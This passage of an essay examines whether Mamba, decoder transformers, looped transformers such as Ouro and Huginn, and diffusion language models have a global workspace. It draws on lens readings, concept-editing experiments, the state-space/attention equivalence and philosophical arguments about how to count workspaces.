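Getting a model to output a new concept was much easier than getting it to reason with one. In a two-hop question, replacing Brazil with Mexico as the unstated middle step should change an answer about language to "Spanish". Ordinary swaps produced the requested answer in only 5 (Pythia) to 15 (Nemotron) of 90 trials. Part of the reason is that the models did poorly even without an edit. The three Mambas answered 20, 25 and 27 of the 90 original questions correctly, and Pythia answered 19.

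Sign-guarded steering often made the models output the new concept itself instead of using it to answer the question. For example, when the models were asked for Einstein's first name and the edit replaced Einstein with Newton, the three Mambas and Nemotron all answered "Newton" instead of "Isaac".

The edit's success also depended on where Wang and Reid made it. The table gives the number of requested answers out of 90. The last row uses an older edit that pushes away from the new concept whenever x · a is negative.

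| Model and edit | Residual stream only | State only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, sign-guarded | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Mamba-2, sign-guarded | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Mamba-3, sign-guarded | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Nemotron, sign-guarded | 16 | 5 | 1 |
| Mamba-3, older edit | 3 | 12 | 14 |

In Mamba-3, the most striking case, editing the state alone gave 16 requested answers, one of which the model had already given without an edit. Editing the residual stream as well reduced the total to zero. In one trial, the edit changed an elephant to a snake, and the requested answer was "tongue". The state-only edit produced "tongue", but the joint edit produced "snake". For 11 of the 16 successes, the joint edit produced the new concept's name, as in this example.

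If the state and the residual stream were two views of one store, pushing both towards "snake" should work at least as well as pushing one. The zero result from pushing both suggests that they affect the answer by different routes, which can interfere with each other. A strong push in the residual stream may put "snake" straight into the output before the model can apply the relation, but Wang and Reid leave the mechanism open.

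I think these results show that the two carriers can disturb each other, but not that they normally do. In the last row, which uses the older edit, changing both places in Mamba-3 worked slightly better than changing the state alone. A joint sign-guarded edit also applies two full-strength pushes at once, so the total amount of change may cause some of the damage.

None of these experiments tests for a single store. Like the France and China swaps in Claude, each edit covered every position in the prompt, so it would have changed any separate copies together. A test for a single store would need to change one layer's state at one token, then check whether the other layers' states change to match.

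### Two carriers with different jobs

Both the readings and the edits suggest that Mamba carries content in at least two places, the state and the residual stream. These could still form a single workspace, since the brain's workspace is also spread over many cells. But they would have to converge on the same content and change together, and so far they look less coordinated than that.

They also respond differently to ambiguous input. Wang and Reid repeated the test with blended countries to see how abruptly each carrier switches from one country to the other. A smaller width means a sharper switch, and a reading that followed the proportions of the blend would have a width of about 0.8. The states had widths of 0.98 in Mamba-1, 0.92 in Mamba-2 and 0.95 in Mamba-3. The residual streams of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 switched much more sharply, at 0.30 and 0.23, but Mamba-3's switched about as gradually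 as its state, at 0.94. Qwen's residual stream switched most sharply, at 0.10, and Pythia's had a width of 0.41.

If sudden entry is the mark of a workspace, the residual streams of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 look more like a workspace than their states do. A selectivity test supports the same conclusion. In the residual stream, the name of a passage's language appeared far more often when the task required it than when the model was only continuing the text. The difference was 1.00 for Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 and 0.88 for Mamba-3, out of a maximum of 1. In the states, it was 0.125, 0 and 0.375, respectively.

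So Mamba's state, the part that looks most like a single store, behaves more like memory. Its residual stream is more like a workspace, but each position has a separate one, as in a decoder. The store view therefore favours Mamba less than its architecture suggests. The format view doesn't single out decoders either, because the lens also finds concepts in Mamba's residual stream.

It is less clear whether Mamba's two carriers share a format with each other. The lenses translate both into the same coordinates, but in the model, a concept in the state has to pass through the layer's output before it can enter the residual stream. Wang and Reid looked for overlap by taking the 16 directions in which the two translations agreed most closely. Keeping only those directions cut Mamba-2's joint multihop score from 0.679 to 0.233, while removing them left it at 0.643. The directions the two carriers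 most clearly share therefore hold only a small part of what the lens can read. The carriers may also overlap in the remaining directions.

Research on how Mamba recalls facts suggests that models can carry information differently and still perform similar computations. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) intervened on a Mamba model's components to see which affected recall. Some middle-layer components had strong effects at the subject's last token, and later layers mattered most at the end of the prompt. Transformers show the same pattern, although a decoder can use attention to fetch a fact from the subject's position, whereas Mamba has to carry it forward in its states. If the two kinds of model do recall facts similarly, a running state may make little difference to how content is used, even if it matters for counting stores.

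### The unread cache

Wang and Reid read Pythia and Qwen from the residual stream alone, so comparing their figures of 7.5 words for Mamba-1 and 2.1 for Pythia may overstate how much more of the past state-space models retain. A causal decoder keeps information about earlier words in its key-value cache, so it doesn't need to store them in the vector at the current position. Wang and Reid note that they did not read Nemotron's cache, and the same omission affects their figures for Pythia and Qwen.

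Their published ranges allow a fairer comparison. For each recurrent model, the lower bound is the count for the states, and the upper bound adds the count for the residual stream. Subtracting the lower bound from the upper gives the count for the residual stream alone.

| Model | States | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| Mamba-3 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Pythia | none | 2.1 |
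| Qwen | none | 0.7 |

Pythia does better than all three Mambas when only their residual streams are compared. The large difference in the published comparison comes entirely from reading Mamba's memory but not the transformers'. Pythia's cache clearly holds a lot, since even the smallest Pythia beat the largest Mamba at looking up numbers in a long phone book. Gurnee and colleagues found about six words from a list in Claude's J-space at a time. They used a different counting method, but a decoder's residual stream can evidently hold about as many words as Mamba's states did here.

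The recovery scores need the same caution. On order of operations, Pythia's residual stream scored 0.736 and Mamba-2's scored 0.460. Mamba-2 scored higher than Pythia only when Wang and Reid included its state, and nobody knows what Pythia would score with its cache included. The models also differ in training, vocabulary and ability, and Qwen is about ten times the size of the largest Mamba. Wang and Reid themselves say that their comparisons between models don't isolate the effect of architecture.

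A lens for the cache should be possible, because one can measure how a stored key or value affects the final layer, just as one can for a state. *Jacap* (2026) applies a Jacobian to cached entries to choose which ones to keep when memory is short, but it doesn't read concepts from them. A rougher method would apply existing lenses to the residual streams at all 80 words. Each layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream at the same position, so this would show what information was available for computing the cache. Huang and Wang fitted their lens for vision-language decoders across image, text and template positions, giving the three groups equal weight. A cache lens would need a similar rule for averaging over very different positions.

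If a cache lens found all 80 words, Mamba would lose its apparent advantage in retaining the past, but the decoder still wouldn't have a single shared store. Its 80 words would be spread across 80 separate sets of keys and values, and each later position could attend to some sets and not others.

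## Whether a workspace must send its contents back

In the brain, workspace contents go forward to speech and action and also return to the processes that supplied them. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus crosses the threshold of awareness, activity spreads suddenly and then lasts. According to Dehaene and Naccache, this includes amplifying the circuits that first extracted the information. Loops between cortical areas, and between the cortex and the thalamus, keep the content active.

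A network could have a shared format, or even a single store, and still only move information forward. Sending contents back is therefore a separate requirement, and none of the three architectures fully meets it.

### Three routes back

Content can return in three ways. It can go from a later position to an earlier one, as when "muddy" changes the vector at "bank". It can go from a later layer to an earlier one, so that a process near the bottom of the stack receives a result computed near the top. Or the network's output can become part of its next input.

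| | Later to earlier positions | Later to earlier layers, within a forward pass | Output to input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard encoder | yes | no | no |
| Causal decoder | no | no | yes, when generating text |
| State-space model | no | no | yes, when generating text |

The table is based on how each architecture is wired, not on a published comparison. The last row may look odd because Mamba has a recurrent state. Each layer's state feeds into its own next value, which can sustain content from word to word. But the state passes only to the same layer at a later word, so nothing returns to a lower layer or an earlier position. The brain's loops both sustain content and send it back.

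### The argument that return is essential

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long take broadcast to mean that workspace information reaches all the modules, which must include the module it came from. In Claude, the J-space starts to carry meaningful content about 38% of the way through the layers. Earlier layers never receive that content during the forward pass that produced it, so the broadcast would miss any specialised processes there.

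The gap is easier to see in models that take images. In the vision-language models that Huang and Wang studied, a vision encoder processes the image and passes the result to a causal decoder, which combines it with the question. They showed one model an image of a blue cup on the left and a yellow book on the right. A question about the object on the left made "cup" more readable than "book" in the decoder's workspace layers, and a question about the object on the right did the reverse. The colour of the object in question also tended to be more readable than the other colour, though neither question asked for a colour.

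None of this can reach the vision encoder, because it processes the image without the question. Its vectors for the cup are the same whichever object the user asks about. On Dehaene and Naccache's account, the visual circuits that picked out the cup in a person would become more active once the cup entered the workspace. The decoder can select among the encoder's results, but it can't make the encoder process the cup in more detail.

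An opponent can reply that the model answered both questions correctly. Sending contents back would matter more when the first analysis was wrong or incomplete and a process had to redo its work using what other processes had found.

### Depth in place of time

Transformers lack the brain's self-sustaining activity, but Dehaene and Naccache offered the succession of layers and the loop a model forms by reading its own text as partial substitutes. Gurnee and colleagues add that a network without loops can do whatever a recurrent one does, for as many steps as it has layers. Suppose one step moves a number halfway towards 10. Starting from 0, three passes through a loop give 5, 7.5 and 8.75, and so do three layers that each perform that step. Only the loop can then continue to 9.375 and beyond. Within their limit, the layers are more flexible because each can have different weights, whereas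 a loop uses the same weights at every step.

A stack of layers can replace a loop only if it has another copy of the process higher up, because it can't send a result back to the same one. Working out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for instance, takes two additions with a doubling in between. The intermediate results appeared in Claude's J-space at successively later layers, so if the model did the steps in that order, it must have been able to add at two different depths. Training apparently made addition available at both depths, but it may not have done the same for rarer skills. A process that exists only in the early layers can't use a conclusion reached in later layers of the same pass.

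Gurnee and colleagues also answer recurrent processing theory, a rival account on which perception becomes conscious only when later brain areas feed back to earlier ones. They note that the theory rests on evidence that conscious perception takes longer than a single forward sweep. The number of steps in series may therefore be what matters, and a deep network can supply those steps without feedback. But they say they don't know whether depth in a transformer is similar enough to recurrence in a brain to support the same functions.

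The disagreement is partly about what makes two systems equivalent. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories of consciousness by the level of description each treats as critical. Two of these levels are the computation a system performs and its internal causal structure. A loop and a stack of layers that compute the same result could match in computation but differ in causal structure. A functional definition of a workspace favours the computational level, which makes depth a reasonable substitute for loops, at least for short chains of thought.

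### Generated text as a loop

Writing tokens lets a model do more sequential processing than its layers allow in one pass, though only a token returns to the bottom of the stack each time. A 64-layer decoder that writes ten tokens can chain up to 640 layers of processing. Gurnee and colleagues contrast this with a person, who can hold a thought and develop it over many cycles without putting it into words.

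Dehaene and Naccache mention that Claude produces a stream of words when asked simply to talk to itself, and that removing the J-space disrupts this stream. This is evidence that the stream depends on the J-space, but weaker evidence that any particular content stays active from one token to the next, because each forward pass could rebuild that content from the cache.

The brain may also rebuild contents, though. Gurnee and colleagues point to theories in which human working memory stores some items in temporary changes to synapses, without continuous firing, and reactivates them when a cue arrives. If those theories are right, a decoder that looks up a past vector is doing something people also do, but the decoder does it far more reliably.

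### Transformers with loops in depth

Some transformers send the results of later layers back to earlier ones. Wang and Reid examined two of them, Ouro and Huginn, in the study that preceded their work on Mamba. Ouro, with 2.6 billion parameters, runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times. Huginn, with 3.5 billion, has two opening layers, a core of four layers that it can repeat a variable number of times, and two closing layers. Wang and Reid ran the core sixteen times. They treated every use of a layer as a separate layer, which gave Ouro 192 layers and Huginn 68, and then fitted Jacobian lenses as usual. Their baseline was Qwen 3.6 27B, an ordinary decoder with 64 layers.

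Ouro's loops refine content. When a prompt asks about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the lens shows only "boots", "footwear" and "shoe" in the first loop. "Italy" appears in the second loop and remains through the last two. For an easier question, about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" ranks first by the end of the first loop.

In a brain, one would expect a loop to keep such content active. Wang and Reid tested whether "Italy" travels from one of Ouro's loops to the next. They took a vector that represented Italy, multiplied it by the averaged Jacobian between two points in the network, and checked whether Italy was still the top word at the destination. In every case, they had separately confirmed that the network's actual vector at the destination also represented Italy.

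| Journey | Layers crossed | Similarity to the real vector | "Italy" arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers to the end | 39 | 0.19 | yes |
| Ouro, within one loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | yes |
| Ouro, second loop to third | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | no |

Comparing the first and last rows rules out the explanation that the matrix simply gets worse over long distances. In Ouro's failed case, the concept was missing even though the predicted vector resembled the real one more closely than in Qwen's successful case. Wang and Reid trace this to Ouro's training. Its developers trained the output layer on the result of every loop, so each loop converts what it has computed into a form close to output tokens. The next loop has to convert it back, and an averaged matrix can't reproduce that conversion.

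The test shows that Italy doesn't cross the boundary in the same format, not that the third loop starts from nothing. When Wang and Reid swapped a concept in the second loop and the edit failed, the new answer typically reached rank 7 by the end of that loop and fell back to 44 by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place. Removing one concept's direction from the second loop changed none of 42 correct answers, but removing ten directions left only 6 correct. Later loops can evidently repair small damage, probably by reading the original text again, but they still depend on what the second loop computed.

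An edit lasted only if it covered every remaining loop. Swaps across loops two to four redirected 38% of answers, close to the 42% for Qwen, while swaps in a single loop redirected 21% to 29%.

### Huginn's short memory

When Huginn is asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" is in its state by the second or third recurrence and remains readable through all sixteen. This persistence makes Huginn look more like a brain at first, but no single lens can follow the word that far. Each lens works only within about two recurrences of the point for which Wang and Reid fitted it, so they needed a series to trace the word. Edits have the same limit. An edit near the end worked as well as one that also covered earlier recurrences, and an edit slightly too early did almost nothing.

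The persistence arises because Huginn feeds the output of its opening layers into the core again at every recurrence. When Wang and Reid removed this input at the eighth recurrence, the answer's median rank went from 11 to 2,749 at once and then to about 40,000, which is chance level. Removing the input may have broken the network rather than revealed a short memory, since Huginn never ran without it in training. A second experiment avoids this problem by replacing the input with a different prompt partway through. In all 30 trials the model gave the new prompt's answer, even when the change came at the twelfth recurrence. The old answer faded within about two recurrences.

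The second experiment alone would not be conclusive, because a person's working memory also changes when new information arrives. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that Huginn keeps recomputing its content from the text and holds very little of it in the loop. Ouro's loops also rebuild content, by a different method. Neither model has the self-sustaining activity that Dehaene and Naccache find missing from transformers.

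### Steering a thought and planting one

Huginn also shows that content can be easy to redirect but hard to introduce. In one test, Wang and Reid replaced an item that the model had chosen and was about to name. The new item was among the model's top five words in 124 of 126 trials (98%), the best result of the three models. In the other test, they planted a concept unrelated to anything the model was computing and asked it to name the thought. None of 97 concepts reached the top hundred words. The strongest injections had some effect, raising the concepts' median rank from 40,666 to 16,258, but the model was still far from reporting them.

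Once content is in a global workspace, its origin shouldn't matter. Huginn's failure suggests either that the planted concepts never entered the workspace or that its loops favour content with a source in the text. The second possibility would fit the fact that Huginn recomputes everything, because it could not regenerate a planted word from the prompt.

Wang and Reid favour an explanation based on training. Ouro was the only one of the three models to name planted concepts, putting them first in 31% of trials, and the only one whose developers explicitly trained the output layer on every loop. But in Wang and Reid's later results, Mamba-3 and Nemotron often named words planted in their states, although neither has loops in depth. Training on every loop may help a looped transformer report new content, but it can't be the only way for a model to do so.

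### What the loops do and don't add

The looped models had most of the workspace signs that Wang and Reid looked for, but so did Qwen, which has no loops. Qwen was closer to the theory in two respects. Its vectors switched from one blended country to the other over a width of 0.10, compared with 0.55 for Ouro, and Huginn showed no sharp switch within the range its lenses could cover. Qwen's middle layers also showed a cleaner separation than either looped model between tasks that needed a passage's language and tasks that didn't. If returning content to earlier layers caused sudden entry into a workspace, one would expect the looped models to switch more sharply than Qwen.

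However, Qwen is about ten times the size of Ouro, and the models also differ in their training. Further training on reasoning reduced Ouro's width to 0.20 without changing its loops. It is fair to conclude that loops in depth aren't necessary for the signs these tests measure. The tests provide less evidence about holding a thought in reserve, which is much of what the brain's loops are supposed to do. Wang and Reid argue that the lens misses content with no current influence on the next token, so it can't distinguish a concept that is absent from one that the model is keeping for later.

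The study also didn't test the effect of the causal mask, because all three models process text from left to right. Ouro can send "bank" through its layers four times, but no number of passes would let it use the later word "muddy" when processing "bank". The experiment varied whether information could return to earlier layers, but never allowed it to return to earlier positions.

Comparing a standard encoder with a decoder wouldn't isolate the mask either, because the decoder generates text and the encoder doesn't. Replacing the decoder with Mamba changes the form of memory as well. A bidirectional network that generates text and a state-space model with access to later words help separate these variables.

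### Diffusion: a bidirectional network that rereads its own output

A diffusion language model starts with noise and turns it into text over several steps. During training, the network learns to reverse a process that gradually corrupts real text. In masked diffusion, this process replaces words with blanks. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes masked diffusion as the basis of most open-source diffusion language models.

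To write "The bank was muddy", a diffusion model could begin with four blanks. On the first run, it might fill in only "The" and "was". The second run takes the partly filled sentence as input and adds "muddy". On the third run, the model can use "muddy" to fill the remaining blank to its left, which makes "bank" more likely than "lecture". A causal decoder has to choose "bank" before it generates "muddy". The diffusion model therefore has two of the return routes, from later positions to earlier ones and from output to input.

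DiffusionGemma, a 2026 model with 26 billion parameters, uses random words in place of blanks. *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains the procedure. The model starts with a canvas of up to 256 slots, each filled with a random token. At every step it reads the whole canvas, keeps its high-confidence predictions, and fills the other slots with new random tokens. The canvas becomes text after a few steps.

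The canvas has a good claim to be a workspace, though nobody seems to have proposed it as one. It is a single store that every position can read at the start of the next run. Only high-confidence predictions enter it, and its contents affect which predictions come next. It also has a small capacity. DiffusionGemma has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so each slot holds at most 18 bits, and a full canvas of 256 slots holds at most 4,608. The vectors in one layer have 2,816 numbers per position, which at 16 bits each comes to about 11.5 million bits across the 256 positions. If only the canvas passes from one run to the next, it carries about 2,500 times less information than a single layer holds. A decoder with the same vocabulary returns at most 18 bits per run, although its cache also carries information forward.

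The claim has two weaknesses. First, slots don't really compete, since every slot ends up with a word and confidence decides only when. Second, the canvas holds only words of the answer, so on each run the model would have to work out again any concept it needs but never writes, such as "spider" when it is counting legs. Within a run, the network is an ordinary bidirectional one, with no limit on what its positions exchange.

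Long texts weaken the first return route. *Efficient Parallel Samplers for Recurrent-Depth Models* (2025) describes block diffusion, in which a model revises one chunk of text, freezes it, stores its keys and values, and moves on. Later words can then change earlier ones only within the current chunk. The same paper applies a diffusion-style procedure to a model that loops in depth, as Huginn does. That model normally takes 32 recurrences to produce one token. With the new procedure, it had committed to eight tokens after 32 recurrences, because it drafted later words while still refining earlier ones. This makes looping in depth similar to repeated drafting, but changing how the model generates text doesn't remove its causal mask.

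### State-space models that read in both directions

A state-space model can read later words if it processes the text twice, once from each end. Besides its usual state, which summarises everything up to position t, each layer then has a second state, r_t, which summarises everything from position t to the end:

r_t = A′ r_(t+1) + B′ x_t

Here x_t is again the input at position t, and the layer combines the two states in its output. In the earlier example, the inputs were 1, 2 and 3, and each step kept half of the previous state. If the backward state follows the same rule, with B′ = 1, the states are as follows.

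| Position | Input | Forward state | Backward state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.25 | 3 |

If the last input changes from 3 to 5, the forward states at the first two positions stay the same, but the backward state at position 1 rises from 2.75 to 3.25. In the same way, the backward state could carry information from "muddy" into the representation of "bank".

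This keeps the feature that made Mamba attractive, since information still has to pass between positions through states of fixed size. Position t reads two of these states, however long the text is. An encoder also gives each position access to the whole text, but without limiting the information to a fixed-size state.

Reading in both directions requires a second state in every layer, so a model with 64 layers would have 128. The two states in a layer hold different things. At "bank", the forward state contains "The" and the backward state contains "muddy", and they are combined only in the layer's output. From the second layer on, the difference may shrink, because each position's input already includes information from both sides. The two states could come to hold much the same content, or they could specialise. The architecture permits either, so we would need to examine a trained model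 to find out which happens.

Reading backward also requires a complete text, so such a model can't write one word at a time as Mamba does. It could serve as the network inside a diffusion model, which only needs a network that reads in both directions. The combined system would pass information between positions through a fixed-size channel, send information from later words back to earlier ones, and take its own output back as input. Within a single run, however, later layers still couldn't send information back to earlier ones.

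### The missing lens studies

There appears to be no published workspace study of a text encoder or a text diffusion model, with the Jacobian lens or any other method, although the field is young and one could exist without being widely known. Wang and Reid's Mamba results don't cover bidirectional models, because all the models they studied were causal.

The most closely related papers address other questions. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) looks for circuits, the small sets of components behind particular behaviours, in decoders retrained as diffusion models. A decoder and its retrained version would suit a workspace study well because both start from the same weights. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods, describes a lens for text-to-image models and DecoderLens, which lets a decoder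 read an encoder's intermediate layers. These methods show what information a layer contains, but not whether many processes share it.

Huang and Wang come closest, because their lens reads a vision encoder. In one image it labelled a plant pot "cup" at layer 18 and "plant" at layer 25, so the content at a single location can change with depth. But they fitted the lens by measuring how the encoder's vectors affect the decoder's words. The workspace they identify is in the decoder, so their results describe what a bidirectional network supplies to a workspace outside it.

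Within one run of a diffusion model, the lens method would need little change beyond averaging over effects on earlier positions as well as later ones. Extending it across runs is harder because the model picks a token for each slot between them. A tiny change to a vector usually leaves that choice the same and occasionally flips it, so there is no useful derivative to average, and the lens would have to stop at the edge of each canvas.

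## Whether the count depends on how the computation is run

A program can run Mamba-2 on a 1,000-word prompt in two ways. It can update the recurrent states after each word, or process many words at once and compute the states at only a few points in the prompt. Both methods use the same trained weights and give the same outputs, apart from rounding. Programs normally use the second method to read the prompt and the first to write the reply. So if the recurrent state is the workspace, it is unclear whether Mamba-2 has a workspace while it reads the prompt.

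### A recurrence that is also attention

The two methods agree because some state-space layers compute exactly what a masked form of attention computes. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, proved this for layers in which the retention A_t is a single number, a_t, and built Mamba-2 on the result. Leaving out the direct path from input to output, such a layer follows

s_t = a_t s_(t−1) + B_t x_t

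y_t = C_t · s_t

Here x_t is one number from one channel, while s_t, B_t and C_t are lists of equal length. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Starting from an empty state and substituting each line into the next gives

s_1 = B_1 x_1

s_2 = a_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2

s_3 = a_3 a_2 B_1 x_1 + a_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3

Each input enters once, and every later retention factor then shrinks it. Combining the state with C_t gives the output as a sum over all positions j up to t:

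y_t = sum over j ≤ t of (C_t · B_j) × (a_(j+1) × … × a_t) × x_j

When j equals t there is nothing to multiply, and the product of retention factors is 1.

This is a form of attention. C_t acts as the query, B_j as the key and x_j as the value. The retention factors act as a mask that blocks later positions and fades earlier ones. Unlike ordinary attention, it has no softmax, so the weights needn't sum to one.

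With inputs 1, 2 and 3, a retention of 0.5, and B and C equal to 1, the weights are as follows.

| Output | Weight on 1 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| y_2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| y_3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.25 |

The last row is 0.25 + 1 + 3 = 4.25, the same value the recurrence gave earlier. Dao and Gu describe masked attention as a function and the two calculations as different algorithms for it. One algorithm compares every query with every key, then adds up the values. The other first combines keys and values into a running state, then applies the query.

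### The limit on memory is the same in both

The attention form loses the same information as the recurrence, even though each position reads all the earlier inputs directly. Suppose the example continues to a fourth token. The first two inputs have weights of 0.25 and 0.5 in the third output, and 0.125 and 0.25 in the fourth. The second pair is half the first, so both outputs depend on the same combination of the two inputs. Sequences that begin with 1, 2 and 3, 1 therefore produce the same later outputs if the inputs that follow are the same, even if the program never calculates the state of 2.5 that they share.

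Dao and Gu prove the general version. In a table of the weights with a row for each output and a column for each input, any block on or below the diagonal has a rank no higher than the number of entries in the state. The fixed capacity that made the recurrent state attractive as a workspace is therefore a property of what the layer computes, whether or not there is a state in memory.

### Few states for the prompt, one for the reply

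Mamba-2's usual method for long inputs mixes the two algorithms. The program cuts the text into chunks and computes each chunk's outputs in attention form, as if the chunk began with an empty state, along with the state the chunk would leave behind. It then passes the states from chunk to chunk and adds the effect of earlier chunks to the outputs. If the example's first chunk is 1 and 2, it leaves a state of 2.5. The input 3 gives 3 by itself and half of 2.5 adds 1.25, so the result is again 4.25.

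Dao and Gu's sample code uses chunks of 64 tokens by default. For a 1,024-token text, one layer would form the following numbers of running states.

| Method | Running states formed |
|---|---|
| One token at a time | 1,024 |
| Chunks of 64 tokens | 16 |
| Attention form throughout | 0 |

The chunked method also supplies the state at the end of the prompt, which the program needs to write a reply. The program then updates that state once per token. Within a single conversation, the same layer therefore goes from many positions that draw information from one another to one state that carries everything forward. Whether the number of workspaces changes at that moment depends on what one counts, and workspace theorists don't seem to have discussed such a case.

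### Counting by the function computed

If only the relation between inputs and outputs matters, the count can't depend on how the computation is run, because every method gives the same outputs for the same inputs. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) set out a precise version of this view from their earlier work, in which two conditions of a system are the same state if they lead to the same outputs whatever inputs follow. The input sequences (1, 2) and (3, 1) therefore put the example layer in the same state, however the program runs it. Whether a workspace is running would then depend on which differences in past inputs still affect later outputs, and the workspace would exist during the prompt as much as during the reply.

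The problem with this method is that it counts any system as having one state. Two unconnected pocket calculators in a box have one combined state at a time. By the same reasoning, Mamba-2's 64 layer states merge into one, and so would two separate workspaces in a partitioned network. A lookup table that listed the right output for every possible text would also have the same states as the network it copied, but it would have no modules and nothing to broadcast. For texts of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that table would need about 10⁴⁷ entries.

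Kanai and Ma now think the external view is incomplete for this reason. They are writing about consciousness, but the objection is stronger for counting workspaces, because global workspace theory describes how processes inside a system exchange information. We can tell from the function how much information about the past gets through, but not how many places it passes through.

### Counting by the algorithm

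In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that a physical system implements a computation if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. This criterion distinguishes the two methods of running the example layer, although both produce 1, 2.5 and 4.25. In the step-by-step run, the state of 2.5 helps to cause the 4.25, so resetting it to 0 before the third token changes the third output to 3. In the attention form, 2.5 and 4.25 are separate sums over the inputs, so changing the first doesn't affect the second. By Chalmers's standard, only the step-by-step run implements the recurrence.

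Critics have replied that a clever enough mapping could find almost any computation in almost any object. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to conscious AI, includes the related objection that it is a matter of interpretation which algorithm a system implements. The reset test addresses much of this worry here, because relabelling the sums in the attention form as successive states doesn't make one affect the next.

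This way of counting suits global workspace theory because it tracks which contents influence which processes. It also matters for any theory that requires loops. Chandaria and colleagues class recurrent processing theory as computational, but say it predicts that purely feedforward networks will stay unconscious however capable they become. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), Chalmers discusses the objection that nearly all language models are feedforward, notes that global workspace theory also gives recurrence a role, and replies that recurrent language models exist. For Mamba-2, "recurrent" describes a way of running the layer, so it would be premature to judge the trained model without considering how it is run.

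A setting chosen for speed can therefore affect the count. Changing the chunk length from 64 to 128 halves the number of running states in a 1,024-token prompt, but each word influences each later word exactly as before. It would be odd if an engineer could change how unified a system is by adjusting that setting, without affecting anything the system represents outside the layer.

A defender can avoid this by describing the network at the level of whole layers. Both methods give each layer the same inputs and outputs at every position, so the residual streams are identical and only the intermediate values within each layer differ. At this level, both methods run the same algorithm, and the setting makes no difference. This helps the view that a workspace is a shared format more than the view that it is a shared store, because the concepts that the Jacobian lens finds in Mamba's residual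 stream are present under either method, while the recurrent states that Wang and Reid read and edited exist at every token only if the program computes them.

But the choice of level needs a justification. Kanai and Ma call this the grain-selection problem. They require the divisions to reflect the system's own dynamics, but admit that several levels of detail can do this and leave open which one is relevant to consciousness.

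### Counting by the physical process

On a stricter view, the count depends on what happens in the machine. Kanai and Ma illustrate this with a two-bit system. At each step, the first bit takes the second's value, and the second takes the first's old value, flipped if the input is 1. One version keeps two physical registers and overwrites them. Another has a new pair of components for each step, up to some fixed number of steps, and overwrites none. Both versions produce the same outputs. However, an experimenter can hold the second bit at 1 throughout by fixing one register in the first version, but must fix a separate component for each step in the second. Kanai and Ma conclude that the two have different internal organisation, and that only the first has a persistent part. They don't claim that this part matters for consciousness, only that one can have a theory in which it does.

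Mamba-2's attention form has even less that persists, since it has no component for the state at each step. Suppose an experimenter wants to erase everything carried past token 500 of a 1,000-token prompt. The step-by-step run requires resetting one state, while the attention form requires setting 500 × 500 = 250,000 weights to zero in each attention-like unit of the layer. The difference is less clear than in the two-bit system, though, because the program calculates all those weights from the retention factors, and setting the factor at token 501 to zero would remove them together. That change can erase the carried information but can't replace it with something new.

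Physical counting also has a problem with memory addresses. A program could store each new state at a new address instead of overwriting the old one. If a workspace had to be the same physical register throughout, the step-by-step run would then have no single workspace, merely because of how the program manages memory. Kanai and Ma could reply that a software register counts if changes to it have the right effects, but that brings their view close to counting by algorithm again.

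Integrated information theory takes the physical approach furthest. It holds that consciousness depends on a system's physical causes and effects, and Φ measures how integrated they are. *Consciousness* (2014), a statement of the theory, holds that a purely feedforward network has a Φ of zero even when it gives the same outputs as a network with feedback. According to Kanai and Ma, the theory applies to a digital computer's hardware, not to the network that the software simulates. Mamba-2's two methods can run on the same chip, so the difference between them need not matter in the way the network diagrams suggest.

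*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) explains the unfolding argument, the main difficulty for theories that tie consciousness to physical structure. A feedforward system can reproduce the behaviour of any system with feedback, so no behavioural test can confirm that the physical structure mattered. The same problem affects any count of workspaces based on physical structure. In *The causal topography of cognition* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, Harnad argues that computation can simulate the causal structure of cognition but not implement it. If he is right, neither way of running Mamba-2 gives it cognition, though it could still have a workspace in the functional sense.

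Workspace theorists have generally given little weight to physical detail. Baars's specialists have no fixed locations, and Dehaene and Naccache treated the J-space's lack of dedicated units as an implementation detail. Their theory is about selection and broadcast, so counting by algorithm probably fits it best. The count then depends on how the model is run. Each Mamba-2 layer has one running store while it generates text, but the case for saying so is weaker while it reads a prompt.

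### Why ordinary attention needs a growing state

The exact match holds for only some layers. In Mamba-1, each number in a channel's state has its own retention factor, so a single mask can't describe them all. The layer's outputs are still weighted sums of its inputs, but the weights can't be written as one query–key score multiplied by one mask. Dao and Gu gave up a little flexibility in Mamba-2 to get that simpler form, which runs faster on modern chips.

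Ordinary softmax attention has no exact fixed-size state of this kind. It weights a value by the exponential of query times key, and for single numbers q and k that is

exp(qk) = 1 + qk + (qk)²/2 + (qk)³/6 + …

Each term splits into a part that depends on the query and a part that depends on the key. A state could therefore keep a running total for each term and use it with any later query. But the series never ends, so an exact state would need infinitely many totals. Stopping after three terms gives 2.5 instead of 2.72 when qk is 1, and 8.5 instead of 20.1 when qk is 3. The approximation is worst for large scores, which a model needs to pick one item out of a long text.

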